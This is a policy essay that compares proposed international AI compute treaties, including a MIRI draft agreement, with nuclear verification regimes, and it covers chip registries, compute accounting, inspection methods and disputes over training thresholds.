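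Horowitz and Kahn also cite the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, but it is only indirect evidence of how well a registry would work. Export controls mostly operate at the point of sale, and nobody regularly counts the buyer's chips afterwards. With a registry and random audits, a buyer who resold 1,000 chips would soon have to explain where they were, though this would not recover the chips. The smuggling does show that many buyers and middlemen are willing to break the rules, and that chips are easy to move.

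Because few companies make the chips, a registry would also depend on companies that want to sell them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes how Jensen Huang, who resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November 2026, spent years cultivating the governments in Washington, Taipei and Beijing so that he could keep selling processors to China. A registry would be safer if inspectors compared the maker's records with the buyer's, as the IAEA compares the sender's and receiver's records for each uranium shipment.

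### Accounting for computation

Inspectors could count every chip and still not know what the chips had computed. All the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant either stays there or leaves, but computation isn't conserved. A chip looks the same after an hour of training a model as it does after an hour of answering questions or standing idle.

Inspectors can nevertheless calculate the most computation that a set of chips could have done by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and running time. This assumes that the chips never waited for data. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s can perform at most 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so inspectors can be sure without logs that these chips didn't complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in that time.

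If the upper bound is above the treaty's limit, the operator has to show what the chips were doing for part of the time. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a record of the work on each chip, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the upper bound then applies only to the hours that remain:

greatest possible undeclared compute = number of chips × peak speed × unverified time

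The table shows how much of a year's chip time inspectors would have to verify to rule out a forbidden run at one site.

| H100s at the site | Most they could do in a year (FLOP) | Time to verify if the cap is 10^24 FLOP | Time to verify if the cap is 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 97% | none |
| 10,000 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 99.7% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 99.97% | 97% |

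These figures are somewhat too strict, because no real run reaches peak speed. At 40% utilisation, an operator could leave two and a half times as many hours unexplained. But inspectors would have to use the peak speed for the shortest number format that works for training, and that speed may be higher than the 16-bit speed assumed here.

A more serious problem is that unverified hours add up. A developer can pause a run and resume it later or at another site, so 100 sites could hide a whole run by each doing a hundredth of it. The world has 16 million H100-equivalents, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take only 0.02% of what they could do in a year. No company could gather unverified time from all its rivals' data centres, but a government could do so within its own borders, so a treaty would have to limit unverified time per country as well as per site.

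Material accountancy has a similar difficulty, because a small percentage of a very large flow can be enough for a bomb. But someone who diverts uranium has to take it somewhere, and inspectors can look for it there, whereas a hidden training run produces only a file.

### Checking the logs

An operator can falsify a log, for example by labeling a training run as "inference". Inspectors could test the entries by repeating some of the work. The operator would hand over the weights from the start and end of a stretch of training, along with the data and the code. The inspectors would run the same calculation and check whether it produced the same final weights, allowing for small rounding differences. They would also have to time it, because an operator could otherwise declare ten hours for a job that takes six and use the chips for something else during the other four.

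Inspectors can check logged work at random, as they can chips. If 5% of the logged work is false, rerunning 60 randomly chosen stretches gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry. If only 0.3% is false, which at 10,000 chips is enough to hide 10^24 FLOP in a year, the same chance requires rerunning about 1,000 stretches. The stretches can be short, so rerunning them need not take much computing power. Finding somewhere to do it is harder. Scher and Thiergart say the work must be rerun in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code and weights, which they call "a tall order".

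Power measurements reveal less but are less intrusive. A busy chip uses far more electricity than an idle one, so a meter can support a claim that chips were switched off. Telling training from inference with a meter is much harder if a government is trying to deceive the inspectors, for example by making one look like the other. Scher and Thiergart think it might be feasible if inspectors could see the code for a while and learn what each kind of work looks like on the meter.

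Inspectors could limit the network to make large training runs impractical, rather than try to identify what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a very slow one to the outside, which can carry the text of answers but not training updates. At the speeds assumed earlier for a model with a trillion weights, 128 H100s produce about 6,400 tokens, or roughly 26 kilobytes, per second. At that rate, sending one full set of 16-bit updates would take two and a half years.

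The limit is less secure than that figure suggests. Compression as strong as Covenant-72B's would cut the transfer to about six days. A group of 128 H100s could also reach 10^24 FLOP on its own in seven and a half months. The slow connection can still send out the attempts used in reinforcement learning, because they are ordinary text. Bandwidth limits are therefore a fairly good way to enforce a cap on conventional training only if the cap is high.

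Other methods depend on the chip itself. Belfield describes a proposal to send puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing else about what the chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip, takes snapshots of its memory and compares them with the declared job. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version within two years and fit it to existing chips. Most of the methods they reviewed needed years of further research.

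Inspectors can also get evidence from people. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work well, and neither requires new hardware. A large secret run needs engineers, and at least some of them would know what it was for.

### Inspection reveals secrets

An inspector can weigh a cylinder of uranium without learning how the centrifuges work. But to repeat part of a training run, an inspector needs the weights, data and code, which are what developers most want to keep secret. Even from the logs, a rival could learn how large a run was and when it started.

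Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that better monitoring can make this conflict worse. He considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Each extra check makes cheating easier to detect but may also expose something of strategic value. If a government withholds access to protect its secrets, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining uncertainty to demand still more checks. Better AI tools add to the problem because inspectors can use them both to find a hidden run in power readings and to work out secrets from the same readings.

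Daley's precedent is the negotiation over nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Negotiations over AI could end in a similar way, if the parties agree on a count of chips but not on checking what the chips do.

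Limiting what inspectors can see can ease the conflict. Under the New START treaty, Russian and American inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their shape. Sastry and colleagues hope for a computing equivalent, in which hardware reports perhaps a single bit, indicating whether the work followed the rules. If it worked, this would answer much of Daley's objection, since an inspector who receives one bit has little to analyse. But both governments would have to trust the hardware. China might suspect a back door in a processor designed in America, and its experts would want to examine the design in detail to rule that out. That examination could itself help them defeat the hardware.

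Daley also limits his argument to governments that would rather be warned of each other's progress than hide their own. A country that expected its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to join, even if the monitoring protected its secrets well.

### Civilian programmes and rival arsenals

Proposals for checking AI often combine two kinds of nuclear verification that developed separately. Panda (2026), writing with James McKeon in *Trust, but P(verify)*, distinguishes them by purpose. The IAEA works within a country to check that its civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, mainly by looking for diverted material. In arms control, countries check whether their rivals keep to agreed limits on weapons or tests. Arms control methods vary by treaty, from very intrusive inspections to a network of remote sensors.

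In material accountancy, an outside agency checks a country's records of its nuclear material, and most of the countries that have to accept these checks have promised never to own nuclear weapons. The countries that already had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 could keep them, though they volunteered some of their civilian plants for inspection. The United States and China own much of the hardware that an AI treaty would have to cover. Both already have the technology, and they would be checking each other as rivals rather than submitting to an outside agency.

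For chips, the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow may therefore be a better model than the IAEA's uranium accounts. Missiles, like chips, are separate objects with serial numbers. Each side declared how many it had and where they were, then let the other visit a limited number of sites. This precedent is encouraging for a chip registry. It helps less with computation, because the treaties limited how many missiles each side had, and inspectors didn't need to work out how those missiles had been used.

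Panda and McKeon say that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical, and they expect the same for AI. They also warn against planning for the worst case, because a system that had to catch every violation would probably be too intrusive for anyone to accept. A system that catches most large violations may be enough to deter cheating on that scale.

Baker argued in 2023 that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying large training runs would be no harder than problems governments have already managed in nuclear arms control. He found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification systems for civilian nuclear programmes, missiles or nuclear tests. That record is reassuring, but it is based on only a few known attempts at serious cheating and excludes any violation that went undetected.

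His conclusion also depends heavily on the preparation. Governments would first need a secure and affordable way to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets, a problem Daley thinks may get worse as monitoring improves. More than three years later, Ansari still lists on-chip meters among the mechanisms that need research.

Baker also recommends setting up an incomplete system early and making it easy to extend. The IAEA's safeguards grew this way. They covered only research reactors at first, and all declared nuclear sites by the end of the 1960s. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones they visited, and governments then gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared sites. Registering chips at the factory would be a comparable first step for AI, and governments could take it before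 agreeing on any cap.

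## Which nuclear limits do proposed AI treaties keep, change or drop?

The Iran deal capped centrifuges, enrichment level and stockpile together, because any one cap alone could have been evaded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also combines several limits, which are the strictest of any AI treaty proposed so far that specifies numbers. Four researchers at MIRI published this draft in November 2025, with a list of precedents for each article. Most of the precedents come from arms control, such as the START treaties on missiles and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty on battleships. The draft cites the Iran deal only as a case where limits led to sanctions being lifted, so the pairings in the table are an interpretation.

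| Limit on enrichment | Nearest provision in the AI draft | Kept, changed or dropped? |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment to at most 3.67% | No training run above 10^24 FLOP | Changed to a cap on the work done |
| At most 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride | No cap on weights, but at most 10^23 FLOP of further training for an existing model | Dropped and replaced |
| At most 5,060 centrifuges | No cap on chips in monitored sites, and groups of at most 16 H100-equivalents elsewhere | Changed to a cap on unmonitored machines |
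| Inspection of declared plants | Chips gathered in declared sites, and approval for every training run above 10^22 FLOP | Kept and made stricter |
| Limits on research into better centrifuges | Ban on research into better chips and better training methods | Kept and greatly widened |
| Expiry after 10 to 15 years | No expiry date | Dropped |

The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially be the only members of its Executive Council. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the inspections.

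### The ban on training above 10^24 FLOP

The AI draft limits how much compute can go into each model, much as the Iran deal's enrichment cap limited how much separative work could go into each kilogram of uranium. The draft does not limit how many models a developer may train.

A uranium sample is enough to prove a violation of the Iran deal's enrichment limit, but a model's weights are much weaker evidence of how much compute was used to train it. The AI treaty's drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limited training compute, which can be calculated in advance. Their precedent is a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. It's a fair precedent for using a number, but a 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful now as it was in 1974, while 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a more capable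 model every year.

The draft does fix a smaller problem with the count. Operations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer count in full, and operations on longer numbers count extra. A developer who switches to 4-bit arithmetic therefore finishes a run sooner but isn't allowed more operations.

The draft has a procedure the Iran deal never needed, for changing the limit as the compute requirement falls. The agency's director can change the limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Each council member has a veto, so either China or the United States could restore the old limit by vetoing the change.

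Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel run a broad set of tests and revise the compute threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. This would base the limit on evidence, but only after someone had trained the more efficient model. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the limit would need a substantial safety margin because tests of AI are still imprecise.

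The ban on large training runs is clear, and inspectors could probably enforce it at known data centres. Whether it keeps preventing the same models from being built depends on the research ban and on two rivals agreeing to repeated cuts to the compute limit.

### Approval from 10^22 FLOP

A developer planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to give the agency the code, the data and a compute estimate. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present in person, would then have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, and the agency could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities.

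IAEA inspectors also check uranium long before it is usable in a bomb. In the AI draft, early checks have a second purpose. By testing these mid-sized models, the agency would learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces.

The rule would also cover some distillation. Training a model on 16 million of Claude's answers takes perhaps 3 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would need approval. Inspectors would see the training data and could ask where it came from.

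The number of training runs would make inspection difficult. Training a model with 1.7 billion weights, tiny by current standards, on a trillion tokens takes about 10^22 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could finish that in about 42 minutes. One such site could therefore do more than 12,000 of these runs a year, about four times the number of inspections the IAEA makes worldwide each year. Inspectors would have to live at the large sites and routinely approve most runs, so they might miss an unusual one.

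Sixteen H100s outside the monitored sites would reach 10^22 FLOP in one to three weeks, depending on the number format and utilisation. The drafters accept this because models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless.

### No cap on existing weights

The drafters cite disarmament treaties to justify a limit below the level that developers have already reached. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships. Under START, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads.

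The AI draft has no equivalent of the scrapping, because people everywhere already have copies of many models above its limit. It replaces the stockpile cap with the limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. This is a sensible response to copying because it restricts what people do with the weights rather than who has them.

It is also the weakest of the draft's numerical limits. A group of chips small enough to escape monitoring can reach it in months. The limit applies to each run separately, and the draft does not explain how to add up successive runs on the same model. A developer could train for 9 × 10^22 FLOP, save the weights and resume training from them, much as an enrichment plant can feed its product back into the cascade. The rising enrichment level would reveal this in uranium, but for AI, inspectors at declared sites would have to keep a history of each model and refuse the later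 runs, and nobody would track the training compute used at undeclared sites.

Running existing models would stay legal, provided the chips are monitored. The drafters justify this by arguing that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. They also write that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. Models have become far more capable since August 2025. Because the treaty would allow continued use of every model trained before it takes effect, signing it in 2027 would protect against less than signing the same text in 2025 would have.

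### Chips in monitored sites

The Iran deal limited how many centrifuges Iran could run, even under inspection. In the AI draft, a monitored site may have any number of chips. Only unmonitored groups of chips are limited, to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The reason for this change is that most chips do ordinary civilian work. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a shared building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft mentions a possible limit on chip production but gives no figure.

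How much civilian use could continue depends on the inspectors' tools. If the agency can't confirm that chips are being used within the rules, the draft requires their owners to switch them off. Many of the methods for checking chips still need research, so applying this rule strictly could shut down a large part of the world's AI hardware on the first day. Inspectors could avoid some of these shutdowns by staying on site and slowing the connections between chips, so that the chips can run models but not easily train them.

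Panda and McKeon call definitions one of the most annoying parts of nuclear verification, and a critical one. The draft's definition of a cluster shows why. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over any network, so the scattered groups that trained INTELLECT-1 would be one cluster. The definition also covers hardware that can be adapted for AI, and sets a separate limit of 1,280 gigabytes on a cluster's memory, which 80 gaming cards with 16 gigabytes each would reach. The wording is good, but it doesn't help an inspector at one site recognise part of a larger run.

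The timetable is less carefully drafted. Under one article, governments have 120 days to find and gather every cluster above the limit, but the estimate in an appendix is up to two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. The longer period is more believable, especially as the drafters estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

A country that suspects another of hiding a cluster can request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, and the host must then let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. In these two countries, which matter most, the draft therefore depends on satellites, spies and informants to find hidden chips. Iran had no comparable veto over the IAEA's requests, although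 it has shown since 2025 that a government can keep inspectors out without one.

### The ban on research

The draft's ban on designing more efficient AI chips resembles the Iran deal's limits on advanced centrifuges. In both cases, better hardware would let a violator work faster in a smaller building.

The ban on better training methods has no counterpart in enrichment, where the work required is fixed. The drafters call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think it is unavoidable. If the compute requirement kept falling threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and the drafters doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. They are equally worried about sudden advances, and cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress.

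The proposals cite nuclear secrecy as a precedent. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. A less restrictive precedent is a centre set up in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

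The draft would permit research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery. Government agencies would interview and keep track of researchers, as Barnett also suggests. The drafters count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That is few enough to keep track of, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. The drafters admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to AI without being noticed.

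A research ban would probably slow progress a good deal even if enforcement were patchy, because most researchers obey the law and want to publish. But the numerical limits all depend on the ban, which is the part of the draft that governments would find hardest to verify.

### How long the limits last

Unlike the nuclear limits on Iran, the limits in the AI draft have no end dates, because the drafters don't know how long it will take to make superintelligence safe and think it may take decades.

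Finke surveyed the exit terms of earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once its purpose is achieved. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing to race. Finke therefore recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. Governments would then raise the compute limit in steps as developers met those conditions.

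Any country could leave the MIRI draft with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable all its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. This condition is much stricter than those in the treaties the drafters cite. Without it, a country with working data centres could exceed the limit within days of leaving. The condition might work on a small country, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China comply. The drafters mention that sanctions failed to stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As one alternative, they raise giving the United States and China each a switch that can permanently disable the other's clusters.

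### A thousandfold disagreement

Published figures for the amount of uranium in a bomb differ by a factor of about four. In the AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the thresholds for banning training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of 1,000.

The MIRI draft and the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues include numbers, as do two proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table assumes 40% utilisation.

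| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring from (FLOP) | Ban on computing speed above (FLOP/s) | H100s that could reach the training ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International Agreement* | 10^24 | 10^22 | none | 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 320,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 320,000 |

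A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes 10,000 H100s about 90 days, would be thirty times the limit in the MIRI draft. It would need a licence under the two loosest proposals. The figure for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less certain than it appears, because their text gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of a level that triggers "higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap, who co-wrote both papers, reads it as a ban, so that is probably what Al Ramiah and colleagues intended.

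Part of the spread in proposed thresholds comes from different aims. The MIRI draft is meant to stop general AI roughly where it was in 2025, while a ban at 10^27 FLOP with licences from 10^25 leaves room for larger models under supervision. But even people who shared an aim could disagree widely, because nobody can calculate the right threshold. Research also reduces the compute a model requires. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold fall each year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in three years, which is the whole gap between the highest and lowest bans. If the requirement fell threefold each year, the same reduction would take a little over six years.

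The choice of limit also determines who must enforce it. A ban at 10^27 FLOP is fairly easy to enforce, because no government could overlook a site with 320,000 H100s, but it may permit a dangerous model. A ban at 10^24 is more cautious but much easier to evade, because a site with 320 H100s looks like any other commercial building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, neither Aguirre nor Al Ramiah and colleagues include any measure for finding hidden data centres. That omission may be tolerable at first for Aguirre's limit, but it is serious for a limit a hundred times lower.

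The caps on computing speed most resemble the Iran deal's cap on centrifuges, and they would restore some of the warning time that AI treaties otherwise lack. A cap of 10^19 FLOP/s equals the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. If it covers all the chips working on one training run, a developer at the cap would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. At Aguirre's cap, which is ten times higher, the run would take nine to ten months, close to Iran's breakout time under the deal.

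Such a cap would be hard to introduce now. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which is three times Aguirre's limit and thirty times Miotti's. Its owner could divide it into separate clusters, but training methods that need little communication make it increasingly easy to train a model across them.

Miotti and colleagues also treat post-training differently, in that they would require a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, however little compute it uses. This fits the problem better than a limit of 10^23 FLOP, since a small amount of post-training can add a lot of capability. But it gives inspectors no quantity to measure, and a developer may not know whether a change needs a licence until after making it.

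### Should anyone be using the comparison?

Horowitz and Kahn object to the whole approach in their AI Frontiers commentary. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. They also point out that controlling the most advanced chips won't prevent much if open models only slightly behind the best are good enough for most business, military and criminal uses. That is a strong argument against using hardware controls to limit how people use AI. It is weaker against the treaty drafts, which mainly aim to stop developers from training models much more capable than today's.

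The models they prefer to the IAEA include the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union. These bodies already exist and have experts, and people can work with them without believing in superintelligence.

The FDA is an odd example to use against strict control, because a company can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it. The same rule for AI models would look a lot like the licences Miotti and Aguirre propose. The aviation and telecommunication bodies are better examples of the lighter approach. They work largely because countries gain from following common standards, and an airline that ignores those standards loses access to foreign airports. But a government that secretly trained a more powerful model might gain from breaking the rules, while other countries would share the risk.

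Hatz, who reviewed 43 works, defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that researchers can learn from nuclear history even where AI is unlike nuclear technology. They can borrow its vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, and they can see what will not transfer to AI, as in the many critiques of an IAEA for AI. The history also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because governments in the 1940s seriously considered putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control.

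The nuclear comparison is most convincing as a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The MIRI draft avoids that mistake between the two leading powers by giving China and the United States equal vetoes. But it comes close to repeating the mistake with other countries, which would have to give up large training runs and accept inspections under rules that those two governments could change without them.

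Hatz's sample includes only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and leaves out those that discuss the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case. It can show that researchers find the nuclear comparison useful, but not whether comparisons with aviation or biotechnology would have served them better, or how often the nuclear one misled anyone.

There is some evidence that the comparison misleads. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) describes how American officials have used nuclear history to argue for speed. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and the energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". So the comparison has made ambitious ideas easier to discuss on both sides, but the government has given more attention to the side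 that wants to race. Gibbons still finds the comparison useful for one purpose, showing the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals, whether presidents or heads of AI companies.

Gibbons also quotes two experts who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful, general-purpose model. Sastry and colleagues, who support the comparison with uranium, conceded nearly the same thing two years earlier.

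LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Much of the MIRI draft would need domestic law first, because only national authorities can search a warehouse or make companies report their chips. But domestic rules can't replace a shared limit. The drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.
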